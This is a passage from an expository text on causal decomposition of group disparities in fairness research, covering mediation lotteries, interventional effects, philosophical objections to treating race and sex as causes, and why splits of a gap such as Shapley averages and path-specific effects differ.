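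Jackson and VanderWeele applied the method to American men who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. By 2006 or 2007, the difference between White and Black men's average log wages was 0.41, so Black men earned about a third less. Fryer had earlier found that most of the difference disappeared after controlling for scores on an armed forces aptitude test. But childhood circumstances, such as family income and the mother's education, could affect both scores and wages, so Jackson and VanderWeele compared four lotteries.

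| What the lottery equalises | Log-wage gap before | Log-wage gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood circumstances | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Test scores only | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The second row corresponds to ordinary mediation analysis. It starts from 0.30 because it compares only men from similar backgrounds, so it leaves out the part of the wage gap that comes from Black boys growing up poorer. The last row shows what would happen to the wage gap if schools closed the whole gap in scores but families stayed as unequal as before, which is the policy question Fryer's analysis raised.

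This fall of about two thirds is close to what Jackson and VanderWeele got when they repeated Fryer's analysis without childhood circumstances. The estimate is imprecise, since the remaining gap of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.34. It also depends on the measure of education. When they equalised years of schooling instead of test scores, the gap fell only to 0.30, which they suggest may be because the racial difference in scores was wider than the difference in years.

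The groups can also differ in more than one attribute. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) compares the health of Black women and White men, and considers a lottery that would give Black women the same exposure to childhood abuse as White men. The lottery changes nobody's race or sex, so the analyst need not decide whether sex is part of the attribute or a confounder.

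### Which differences are fair to leave in place

A lottery can ignore people's other characteristics or take them into account, and the choice is partly moral. In *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, Jackson (2019) uses the example of a health system that wants to reduce racial differences in blood pressure control by equalising doctors' decisions to intensify treatment.

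A lottery that gave Black patients treatment at the overall rate for White patients would not account for medical need, so Jackson first matches patients on age, sex, blood pressure and diabetes. Matching on education and private insurance as well could preserve unequal treatment. If doctors treat patients without private insurance less intensively, and Black patients more often lack it, then Black patients would still receive less intensive treatment under the lottery. Jackson calls the characteristics on which the lottery may depend "allowable". Education and insurance are not allowable here, but the analyst still adjusts for them as confounders when estimating the effect of treatment.

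Measuring the gap requires the same judgement. Black patients face more barriers to the care that prevents diabetes, so adjusting for diabetes would remove part of a racial difference in blood pressure control that may be unjust. But failing to adjust for age could hide an injustice. Black patients in the example are younger on average, and younger patients tend to have better control, so the raw gap is smaller than the gap between patients of the same age.

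What to adjust for also depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a regulator ranked clinics by their racial gaps without adjusting for patients' existing illnesses, clinics might avoid the sickest patients.

Standard methods make these choices implicitly. Jackson shows that the usual estimators of natural direct and indirect effects treat every covariate as allowable, both in measuring the gap and in designing the lottery. The linear Oaxaca–Blinder method treats none as allowable. In the wage study, treating childhood circumstances as allowable reduces the measured gap from 0.41 to 0.30 before any mediator is equalised.

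### Interventional direct and indirect effects

Random draws also solve a technical problem with natural effects. Let G(a) be a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution that people with the same Z would have in group a. The interventional effects are

direct: P(Ŷ(1, G(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0, G(0)) = 1)

indirect: P(Ŷ(1, G(1)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(1, G(0)) = 1).

In the running example, the contributions are 0.22 and 0.18, the same as the direct and indirect parts of the causal explanation formula, but the two methods require the analyst to make different assumptions.

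The natural direct effect uses Ŷ(1, M(0)), which combines two hypothetical worlds, one for each group. To estimate it, analysts usually assume that, among people with the same Z, the savings a person would have in one world carry no information about how she would fare in the other. No experiment can test this "cross-world" assumption, because nobody can be observed in both worlds. Pearl acknowledges that even randomising both the exposure and the mediator is not, in general, enough to estimate natural effects. After James Robins and Sander Greenland noted this in 1992, researchers abandoned these effects for nine years.

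Interventional effects don't need the cross-world assumption because they depend only on how the mediator is distributed in each group and how the outcome responds to each combination of group and mediator. This helps when the attribute affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome. For example, group may affect neighbourhood, which affects both savings and repayment. Data then generally cannot determine the natural indirect effect through savings, but they can determine the interventional one if they include neighbourhood.

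*The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization* studies whether inflammation contributes to racial differences in dementia. It repeats its estimates with the random-draw version as a check, for a similar reason. A gene variant more common among the study's Black participants is associated with both inflammation and dementia.

The analyst must still measure the confounders of the mediator and the outcome. If the data omit one, such as family wealth, the interventional effects will be wrong too. These effects still involve switching A from 0 to 1, whereas Jackson and VanderWeele's lottery uses random draws without changing A.

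### Who has a factor and who gains from it

People who would gain most from a mediator are often more likely to have it, and drawing mediators at random breaks this link. Interventional direct and indirect effects therefore need not add up to the total effect, and equalising a mediator may change a gap for reasons unrelated to how common the mediator is in each group.

Yu and Elwert separate these influences. For a factor M that a person either has or lacks, let τ be the amount by which having it would change that person's outcome. The gap is then the sum of four components:

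- Baseline: the gap if nobody had M
- Prevalence: (average τ in group 0) × (share with M in group 1 − share in group 0)
- Effect: (share with M in group 1) × (average τ in group 1 − average τ in group 0)
- Selection: covariance of M and τ in group 1 − covariance in group 0

The last component, selection, is new. Suppose half of each group receives interview coaching. Half the people in each group would be hired if coached, and nobody is hired without coaching. In group 1, coaching goes to exactly the people it would help, so 50% of the group are hired. In group 0, it goes to people at random, so only 25% are hired. Coaching is equally common and, on average, equally effective in the two groups, so the whole gap of 0.25 comes from selection.

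| Component | Savings in the running example | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0 |
| Prevalence | 0.09 | 0 |
| Effect | 0.21 | 0 |
| Selection | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Each component matches one step in a sequence of interventions. First, redistributing M at random within each group removes selection. Drawing group 0's values of M from group 1's distribution then removes prevalence, and finally taking M away from everyone removes the effect component. In the running example, the gap starts at 0.40, stays there after the first step, and falls to 0.31 after the second and 0.10 after the third.

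Jackson and VanderWeele's lottery combines the second step with half of the first, because it randomises M in group 0 only. If coaching reached exactly the right people in both groups, both would have a hiring rate of 50%. Giving group 0 random draws from group 1 would lower its rate to 25% and open a gap of 25 points, even though coaching was already equally common in both groups. A policymaker could not use that figure to work out whether one group lacked coaching. Holding some characteristics fixed in the lottery, as Jackson recommends, can preserve only the part of the link between need and treatment that those characteristics capture.

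Yu and Elwert's identity holds for any form of the outcome equation. Estimating its parts requires measuring the confounders of M and the outcome within each group, and having data on people with and without M at every level of those confounders. If a linear regression with the same slope for everyone in a group is also correct, the prevalence and effect components equal the corresponding Oaxaca–Blinder terms.

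The baseline and effect components depend on which state counts as having the factor. If M=1 meant lacking savings, the effect component in the running example would be −0.09 instead of 0.21, and the baseline would be 0.40. Prevalence and selection would stay the same, so they are safer to report when neither state is a natural starting point.

Yu and Elwert apply the method to college graduation and the income gap between children of richer and poorer parents. They find that selection plays a part that earlier methods missed. They suggest that if the selection component is positive, a cheap information campaign could narrow the gap by helping poorer students judge whether they would benefit from college, even where expanding access is not feasible.

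### Checking each part against the graph

Recent work makes the causal claim one component at a time. Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, divide the variance of an outcome among factors taken in a chosen order. A factor's component is the fall in the average remaining variance when it joins the factors before it:

E[Var(Y | earlier factors)] − E[Var(Y | earlier factors and this one)].

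The components and a residual always add up to the total variance, but a component has a causal meaning only if the graph supports it. In the main example, a patient's social group affects their clinical condition, the hospital they attend and whether they receive timely care. Condition also affects the choice of hospital, and a hidden cause affects both condition and care. If the variables are ordered as group, condition, hospital, the components for group and hospital are causal, but the one for condition is not. An analyst who rejects causal claims about the group can still use the hospital component, since its meaning does not depend on those claims.

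Putting condition first compares groups among patients with the same clinical needs, which treats condition as an allowable characteristic in Jackson's sense. The group component then loses its causal meaning because of the hidden cause, but the hospital component keeps it. Saarela and Karvanen treat the order as part of the question, so they don't average over orders as Shapley methods do. They prefer to combine factors with a common role, such as several clinical measurements, into a single component.

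The paper's percentages are shares of the variance in decisions, which differ from shares of the gap. In the running example with groups of equal size, the gap is 40 percentage points, but the group difference accounts for only about 16% of the variance. The paper's contribution to the study of gaps is therefore its rule for checking causal claims rather than these percentages.

### Reductions do not match a list of paths

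Equalising one factor can close several paths at once, including back-door paths, and equalising different factors can close the same path. In the earlier example of a linear lender with a confounder, the gap of 0.25 divides among four paths.

| What the lottery equalises | Paths it closes | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Z | A – Z → Ŷ and A – Z → M → Ŷ | 0.12 |
| M | A → M → Ŷ and A – Z → M → Ŷ | 0.14 |
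| Both | All three | 0.20 |

The separate reductions add up to 0.26, more than the whole gap, because both include the 0.06 from A – Z → M → Ŷ. Neither includes the direct effect of 0.05, because equalising Z or M cannot remove it. The direct effect stays in the remainder, where it would be mixed with the effects of any other factor the analyst had not equalised. To find out whether the lender uses group membership, the analyst would have to measure the direct effect separately.

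An analyst with access to the classifier can simulate a version of the lottery by replacing one entry in each group 0 file with a draw from group 1's distribution and rerunning the classifier. As before, hidden confounders cannot distort the result. The analyst can also compute τ for each applicant by running her file with and without savings. But the draws may produce unusual files, such as large savings with almost no income, and the classifier's output on those files is weak evidence about real applicants.

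Changing an entry in an applicant's file is also different from changing the applicant's circumstances. For the earlier lender that uses savings and neighbourhood, replacing the neighbourhood entries in group 0's files would reduce the gap by 0.10. Giving group 0 the neighbourhoods of group 1 would reduce it by 0.16, because group 0's savings would rise too. The first figure can be calculated from the program alone, but the second also requires knowing how neighbourhood affects savings. Both calculations assume the lender would keep using the same model after its applicants had changed.

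## The objection that race and sex cannot be separated from what they affect

Direct, indirect and path-specific effects, unlike the effect of equalising a mediator, all require the analyst to imagine changing a person's race or sex while holding something else fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what race and sex are. Causal graphs show facts such as women's choice of subject as effects of sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that many of these facts are part of what it is to be a woman in our society. If so, the arrow from sex to those facts is not causal, and "the direct effect of sex with the mediators held fixed" has no clear meaning.

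### Parts and effects

The parts of a thing can explain what it is like without causing it. A water molecule consists of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but the atoms are not an earlier event that causes the molecule. Philosophers call this relation constitutive.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion, where such relations are easier to see. Suppose a graph has one point for being Catholic and others for attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting that the Pope is infallible. Drawing an arrow in either direction between being Catholic and the other points seems wrong, because these beliefs and practices make Catholicism the religion it is. Individuals can still depart from them. An employer might interview a Catholic who rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. Her case would not show the effect of being Catholic without the Pope, because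 he is still part of what "Catholic" means to everyone else.

Path effects depend on modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one equation in a model without changing the others. In the religious graph, modularity implies that Catholicism would keep its meaning and its other effects even if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this implausible, and they find it equally implausible that sex would keep its meaning and effects if women and men chose the same subjects and careers. Letting users decide which paths are fair does not avoid the problem. Path-specific methods still switch race at the top of a graph and follow the change down, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes.

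Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add a thought experiment in which an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would propose a law against earlobe discrimination. People might propose one if society had long steered those with attached earlobes away from mathematics. On this view, rejecting someone for her sex is a distinctive wrong only because of social patterns that the causal graph represents as indirect effects, so an analyst who isolates the direct effect excludes the patterns that are the reason for measuring it.

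This argument shows that the wrong depends on the social patterns, but not that the patterns are part of sex. Similarly, a word can be offensive only because of its history, but anyone can check whether a letter contains the word without knowing that history.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a similar case about race. Over several centuries, slavery, colonisation, segregation and the hoarding of jobs turned certain physical features into marks of social status. To change only a person's race, an analyst has to equate race with those marks, such as skin colour or a distinctive name. Kohler-Hausmann considers this a mistake for anyone who believes that society, not biology, created racial categories.

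### Two weaker objections

Statisticians have long objected to treating race as a cause because nobody can change a person's race. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland summed up the general principle as "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can get around this practical difficulty, for instance by changing the name on a job application. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, makes a similar point about smoking. The effect of smoking is well defined even though no ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, because we know what the experiment would be. The constitutive objection would stand even if changing race were easy, because an experimenter would still have to say which features are race and which are its effects.

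Poor measurement is a separate problem. Kohler-Hausmann cites research in which observers reclassified successful people as white and unsuccessful people as Black. If that is common, social status affects recorded race, which reverses an arrow in the standard fairness model. Better records could correct this, but they would not show whether a person's neighbourhood is an effect of race or part of it.

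### Imagining the same applicant with another race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to counterfactual fairness. Their example is a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They ask what race would have to be for us to be able to say what the model would have predicted if the same student had been of another race.

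Someone who thinks that races do not exist has no race to vary in a causal model. Others think that races are social positions created by unequal power. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that, on this second view, the category of race is meant to help fight injustice, and an analyst arguably can't vary it apart from that purpose. They reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated. They advise developers to state which concept of race they are using, why they chose it and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

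The step about social positions is the weakest. Citizenship is also a creation of law and politics, yet we can ask whether an employer would have hired the same applicant if she had been a citizen. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe the test as keeping everything else about the applicant the same, but in the original definition only the background terms stay fixed, and her grades and exam score may change with her race. Correcting the description does not answer their question, because somebody still has to decide which features would change.

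### What the objection changes in an admissions case

The Berkeley data are Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Pearl treats department choice as a mediator between sex and admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that "math is a male-y thing", meaning that men's greater tendency to apply for mathematics is part of what sex means in our society.

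We can see what this changes by modifying the earlier stylised version, in which 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science and the rest to arts. Suppose arts departments admit 10% of men and 10% of women who apply to them, while science departments admit 80% of men and 70% of women. The university then admits 59% of men and 40% of women. The causal explanation formula divides this gap of 0.19 into two parts.

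| Part | Size | If sex causes department choice | If department choice is part of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | What women lose because the university treats them differently from men | The average gap within departments, weighted by where women apply |
| Indirect | 0.14 | What women lose because their sex led them to other departments | The part of the gap that goes with men and women applying to different departments |

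The figures are the same on both readings, but they support different conclusions. On the causal reading, the university's use of sex accounts for 5 points, and a critic can ask separately whether the other 14 are acceptable. On the constitutive reading, this division does not establish which decisions were based on sex, because admitting so many more science applicants may itself be a way of acting on sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say explicitly that acting on a constituent of sex is not always wrong, so we need a moral argument about how a university should allocate places when men and women apply to different subjects.

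The two readings can also lead to different predictions. Suppose women begin to apply to science as often as men do. If the departments keep their admission rates, the university will admit 52% of women, leaving a gap of 7 points. But the science departments may have favoured men because they thought of science as a male subject. Once half the applicants are women, the departments might stop favouring men, and the gap would disappear.

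Ordinary feedback could also produce such a result, since admissions staff may change their attitudes when they see different applicants, so the result would not prove that department choice is part of sex. It would still show that a path effect can poorly predict what happens when a whole society changes. The effects defined earlier are averages over individuals, so an analyst can read them as changing one applicant at a time while everyone's attitudes stay the same.

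### Replacing race with a perception or a signal

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effect of perceived race. Such an experiment acts on the decision-maker, not the applicant, and begins when the decision-maker first learns or guesses the applicant's race. Everything earlier, such as the applicant's schooling, can stay fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, call this the predominant view in research on causal inference.

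Résumé audits seem to fit it well. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more. The effect of the name therefore depended on the rest of the résumé, much as the effect of group depends on savings in the running example.

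Kohler-Hausmann points out that the causal interpretation assumes the cue brings to mind the same concept of race in every employer, and that it does not matter how the employer learns the applicant's race. A name may also change how an employer interprets the applicant's college or home town, so two résumés that differ in one line may not be alike in every other respect. She agrees that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they do so because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the experiment isolates race.

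Weinberger defends the audits differently. He treats the name as a signal of race, and the experimenter sets that signal to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names for the race they signaled. They surveyed people about which names sounded Black, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not hear them as Black, although both were disproportionately African-American in birth records.

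Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decides that originals are worth more than near-perfect copies. An experimenter cannot turn a copy into an original, but she can label an original as a copy and see how far the price falls. A status can therefore be socially constructed and still have effects that we can test by changing its signals.

The method works best when there are few signals. In 2017, a theatre production restaged a debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with actors of the opposite sex who copied their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original, and some thought he smiled too much. It is unclear whether this means Clinton's sex had not counted against her, because people judge a man's smile differently from a woman's, and perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Weinberger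 concedes that the question of what sex caused has no clear answer when there is no clear limit to what else should be changed.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, object that this defence depends on treating every disputed feature, including names, colleges and social class, as a signal of race and never as part of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that all these features are only signals. The defence is therefore a reason to reject their view of race, but it doesn't show that causal models are compatible with that view.

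Even if the reply succeeds, it answers the objection only for the direct part of a gap. As Weinberger notes, an employer's perception of an applicant cannot explain the qualifications she already has. Her teachers' perceptions might, but those are different variables. The indirect part depends on one switch of A changing both the applicant's history and the employer's response to her, which no single perception does.

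### Treating the attribute as a bundle

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", some of which a researcher can change. On this view, names or neighbourhoods may be parts of race. Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow do not say which sticks belong in the bundle, or why an audit replaces a name like Greg with one like Jamal rather than some other name.

Mossé and colleagues develop the idea by using two graphs instead of one. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red, which pecks at a crimson object but stops if someone paints it cyan. "Red" and "crimson" cannot be separate causes in one graph, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and keep it crimson. But one graph can describe the bird in terms of broad colours and another in terms of shades, with a rule that assigns each shade, such as crimson or scarlet, to a colour.

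For race, the detailed graph contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name and education, and a rule assigns each combination of features to a race. Changing someone's race means changing enough features for the rule to assign a different race. Since race and its parts never appear in the same graph, neither graph violates modularity.

On this account, race can be a cause even if it has social parts, but only if every way of changing the features that counts as the same change of race has roughly the same effect on the outcome. Mossé and colleagues doubt that this demanding condition always holds. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, may affect callbacks differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". They leave open whether race meets the condition across different settings, which they regard as largely an empirical question.

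The original stylised Berkeley example, in which the university ignores sex, shows why this is awkward for path decompositions. Changing the sex on an application makes no difference, while moving the application from arts to science raises the chance of admission by 70 percentage points. If both counted as ways of changing an applicant's sex, "the effect of sex on admission" would have no single value. A bundle is least likely to act as one cause when paths contribute very different amounts, which is also when decompositions are most interesting.

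The objection does not rule out effects of the separate features, because whether department choice affects admission does not depend on what sex is. An analyst can then read the rest of the graph as a description. The line between sex and department choice means only that men and women apply to different departments, and the 0.05 and 0.14 are the two parts of a comparison like Kitagawa's.

An analyst who makes no claim about what group membership causes cannot separate the indirect part of the gap from the spurious part, because that distinction depends on which features A causes. In the earlier example of the linear lender with a confounder, she can say only that 0.20 of the gap, the sum of the indirect 0.08 and the spurious 0.12, comes from differences in the applicants' features. She can still divide the 0.20 among the individual features.

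Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose instead drawing diagrams of what makes up a category and asking how its meaning would change if the parts changed. Mossé and colleagues argue that this is a causal question too. We can ask whether a woman would have been admitted had she been a man, or had society not regarded science as a male subject. To answer the second question with a path decomposition, someone must specify how people would behave under the new norms. For example, at the university that ignores sex, the gap would close if women applied as men do now, with 59% of all applicants admitted, or if men applied as women do now, with 45% admitted.

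### Switching an input to a classifier

A classifier is a simpler case than an admissions officer because an analyst can switch the group entry in a file and run the program again. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain a controlled direct effect with a similar change, asking readers to imagine that every applicant must report the same sex on the form. An analyst can measure the direct part this way without a theory of what race or sex is. Modularity also holds for the arrows into Ŷ, because the program applies the same rule whatever the analyst enters, at least until its developers retrain it.

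In the running example, the direct part of 0.22 is therefore still a fact about the program. The other 0.18 still measures the difference that the two groups' savings make when the program treats everyone as group 1. The objection still casts doubt on the claim that group 0's approval rate would rise by 0.40 if the same people had been in group 1, because this requires knowing what savings they would have had. Counterfactual fairness and the path-removal step in FACTS need the same information about each applicant.

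The reply extends further for language models. When a model generates a person's education from a prompt that states her race, the step from race to education is also a computation, and an analyst can rerun it with a different word. Plečko's figures for fully generated profiles could therefore describe how the model responds to words, regardless of what race is. The reply does not cover his real-world figures, so the objection still applies to the comparison between the two.

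Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept all of this and deny that it settles much. If a program has no field for sex, the direct part of the gap is zero by construction, but the program may still rely heavily on department choice. If department choice is part of sex, a program that relies on it is still using sex, and the zero shows only that the program ignores the label.

Which entries to switch is also not always obvious. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a US Supreme Court case about the dismissal of a gay man, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, and the dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women. An analyst faces the same choice with a loan file that lists the sex of both the applicant and her spouse, since changing only the applicant's entry also changes whether the couple is of the same sex. If a program reads whole résumés, the analyst must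 decide which names, pronouns, colleges and clubs to change, and it may be as unclear where to stop as it was for the actor playing Clinton.

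## Whether a gap has one correct split

The running example has no hidden variables, sampling error or back-door path, yet the methods still divide its gap of 0.40 differently. Four approval rates are the same under every method.

| | Savings as in group 0 | Savings as in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program receives A=0 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Program receives A=1 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Every method explains the step from 0.32 to 0.72, and all the splits below add up to 0.40.

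| Method | Direct | Indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the direct path first | 0.22 | 0.18 | |
| Switch savings first | 0.31 | 0.09 | |
| Shapley average | 0.265 | 0.135 | |
| Report interaction separately, starting from group 0 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Report interaction separately, starting from group 1 | 0.31 | 0.18 | −0.09 |

The methods differ in how they assign the 0.09 that arises only when the analyst makes both switches. This 0.09 is an interaction between the paths. Savings help an applicant more when the program receives A=1, so on average nine approvals per 100 applicants require both switches.

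These nine approvals occur only when both switches are made, so nothing in the data determines which path they belong to. More data would make the estimates of the four rates more precise, but every row of the table would still be compatible with those rates.

### The case for each choice

The causal explanation formula switches the direct path first, so its direct part measures how much the approval rate for group 0 would rise if the same files listed group 1. This is the effect a rejected applicant from group 0 would ask about, and it is 0.22. The effect is larger for group 1. If the program received A=0 for applicants in group 1, their approval rate would fall from 0.72 to 0.41, so they gain 0.31 from the program's use of group. Choosing which path to switch first therefore means choosing which group's files to start from.

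An argument for switching savings first is that the other order attributes too much of the gap to savings, which people may be willing to excuse. Someone who accepts savings as a basis for lending might accept the whole indirect part of 0.18, but half of it exists only because the program rewards savings more in group 1. If the program treated everyone as group 0, the difference in savings would produce a gap of only 0.09.

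Each split correctly predicts the result of a different repair. If the lender enters A=1 for everyone, a gap of 0.18 remains, and if it enters A=0 for everyone, the gap is 0.09. The Shapley average predicts the result of a more unusual repair, in which the lender tosses a fair coin to decide which group to enter and a gap of 0.135 remains.

People usually defend the Shapley average on the grounds that it treats the paths alike and doesn't require choosing a starting group. Its direct share of 0.265 averages what group 0 loses and what group 1 gains from the program's use of group. This is a reasonable summary if both groups matter equally, but it doesn't describe either group's position.

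Reporting the interaction separately avoids assigning it to a path. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, recommends this partly because every effect then runs in the same direction, from group 0 to group 1, which removes the puzzling minus signs from the causal explanation formula. The analyst must still choose a starting group. Starting from group 1 instead changes both effects and reverses the sign of the interaction, as the last two rows of the table show. Publishing the four rates would let readers compute whichever split they need.

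The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. On the ratio scale, the direct switch multiplies group 0's approval rate by 1.69, the savings switch multiplies it by 1.28, and both together multiply it by 2.25. The product of the two separate factors is 2.16, so the interaction is much smaller than on the difference scale.

### Interaction with the spurious part

Confounders raise the same problem. Suppose a lender's program approves 20% of applicants of any age when it receives A=0. Receiving A=1 raises the approval rate by 10 percentage points for applicants under 40 and by 30 points for older ones. Older applicants make up 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, so the approval rate is 20% in group 0 and 42% in group 1.

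Under the causal explanation formula, the direct effect is measured in group 0, where it is 0.16, and the remaining 0.06 of the gap is spurious. If the direct effect is measured in group 1 instead, it is 0.22, which is the whole gap. Age doesn't affect the decision for anyone the program treats as group 0, so the 0.06 arises only from age and the use of group together.

Plečko gives this kind of interaction its own term, so the gap is the sum of five terms: the direct, indirect and spurious effects, the interaction between the direct and indirect paths, and the interaction between causal and spurious paths. A finer version splits the last term into three, for a total of seven. These also add up to the gap, but seven terms are harder to interpret than three.

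### Testing for interaction

To keep the list short, Plečko proposes testing whether each interaction differs from zero and dropping those the test can't distinguish from zero. If an interaction really is zero, the order of switching doesn't matter and the simple split is unique. An interaction is zero when A doesn't affect the mediator, or when the equation for the end point is the sum of a part without A and a part without M.

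Given the causal assumptions, a nonzero average interaction proves that the paths interact for some people, but an average of zero does not rule out interactions. In one of Plečko's examples, the interaction is +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, so a test on the average misses it, while a test within each half detects it. This cancellation does not affect a split of the overall gap, because both orders give the same averages, but it does matter for splitting the gap within each half.

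Plečko ran five tests on each of ten public datasets. Ten of the 50 results were significant at the 5% level, and three remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The direct and indirect paths interacted significantly in four datasets before the correction. Plečko concludes that analysts may often be able to use the simpler split.

That conclusion may not carry over to classifiers. Only four of the ten comparisons are by race or sex (others concern, for instance, the alcohol content of wine), and all ten use recorded outcomes instead of predictions. A threshold can also create an interaction where the score has none. Suppose the score is 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.2M and the lender approves scores of at least 0.5. The score adds the two effects, but only group 1 applicants with savings pass. With the savings rates of the running example, the gap is 0.70. Switching the direct path first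 divides it into 0.40 direct and 0.30 indirect, while switching savings first makes all 0.70 direct.

The tests can also miss real interactions, and in Plečko's simulations they missed some even in samples of 8,000. An analyst with access to the classifier can do better by running it on both versions of each file and checking whether the effect of savings changes with the group entry.

### Merging and splitting variables

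Shapley shares also depend on how many variables the analyst draws. Suppose that in the running example, group membership affects savings through pay and rent. The analyst can draw this as one path through savings or as two paths, one through pay and one through rent. The direct path's share depends on this choice, even though the program, the applicants and the gap stay the same.

| Graph | Direct share |
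|---|---|
| One path through savings | 0.265 |
| Separate paths, when savings rise only if both pay and rent change | 0.25 |
| Separate paths, when a change in either is enough | 0.28 |

With two indirect paths, the direct path can join first, second or third. If savings rise only once both pay and rent have changed, the direct path usually joins before savings rise, so its average contribution is closer to its smaller value, 0.22. If either change is enough to raise savings, the direct path usually joins after they have risen, and its average contribution is closer to its larger value, 0.31. Shapley flow's restriction on the orders solved the earlier problem of the redundant risk flag, but it doesn't help here because the paths through pay and rent separate at A.

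FACTS makes some of these choices automatically when it merges variables. An analyst who doesn't know whether pay affects rent or rent affects pay may therefore get a different share for the direct path than one who does, even though that path includes neither variable.

The causal explanation formula avoids this problem by treating all the mediators as one block. Its direct part is 0.22 in every row of the table, but it does not separate the contributions of pay and rent.

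### Paths with opposite signs

Giving each path's contribution as a percentage of the gap works well when all the contributions have the same sign, but it can mislead when some are negative. Pan and colleagues list six paths from sex to a prediction of high income in census data.

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Sex → marital status → prediction | 0.116 |
| Sex → working hours → prediction | 0.024 |
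| Sex → marital status → education → prediction | 0.011 |
| Sex → marital status → working hours → prediction | 0.010 |
| Sex → relationship → prediction | −0.013 |
| Sex → marital status → relationship → prediction | −0.031 |

The contributions add up to 0.117, and the first path accounts for 99% of that total. The other five nearly cancel out, because three add 0.045 to the gap and two subtract 0.044. They still matter, since removing only the two negative paths would widen the gap by more than a third.

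The problem is worse when the gap is close to zero. In the simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim where two effects cancelled out, the gap was 0.009 and the direct part was about −0.8, or roughly −8,900% of the gap.

In that simulation, even the signs of the contributions depend on the order of the switches. The path switched first gets about −0.8 and the other gets about +0.8, because the second switch undoes the first. The Shapley shares are both near zero. Depending on the method, the same rates would therefore lead to the conclusion that the direct path harms group 1, helps it, or has almost no effect.

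### When data determine the effect of one path

So far, the disagreement has been about how to combine known rates. When two paths share a variable, the data may not determine the rates themselves. Suppose a lender ignores group membership but uses neighbourhood, R, and savings, M, and neighbourhood also affects savings. The two paths are

A → R → Ŷ

A → R → M → Ŷ.

As before, isolating the longer path gives a person two neighbourhoods at once: her group 1 neighbourhood, R(1), for savings and her group 0 neighbourhood, R(0), for the program. The approval rate is then the sum, over all values of r, r′ and m, of

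P(Ŷ=1 | r, m) × P(m | r′) × P(R(0)=r, R(1)=r′).

If there are no hidden common causes, the data give the first two factors. The third factor is the share of people who would live in neighbourhood r as members of group 0 and in r′ as members of group 1. Nobody is observed in both groups, so data can show how common each neighbourhood is in each group but not how the two neighbourhoods pair up within one person.

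Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like R a recanting witness if a chosen path from A to Ŷ passes through it and it also has a route to Ŷ that the analyst has not chosen. The name refers to the variable having to respond to one value of A along the chosen path and a different value along the other route. They prove that when there is a recanting witness, no data can determine the effect of the chosen paths without further assumptions, even if the analyst could run every possible experiment on the variables. If there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause, the effect can be computed.

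*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the rule in an easily checked form: each arrow leaving A must carry only one value of A. In the example, the arrow from A to R would have to carry 1 for the path through savings and 0 for the path through the program.

### Two models with the same data

Two models show why the data are not enough. In the first, R is a fair coin that A does not affect. In the second, R is the same coin, turned over if A=1. In both, M equals R, and the program approves an applicant only if R and M differ.

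The two models produce the same data. In both, half of each group has R=1, M always matches R, and the program never approves anyone. The models also give the same results in experiments. Setting A to either value leaves R=1 for half of applicants, and setting M to 1 makes the program approve the half with R=0.

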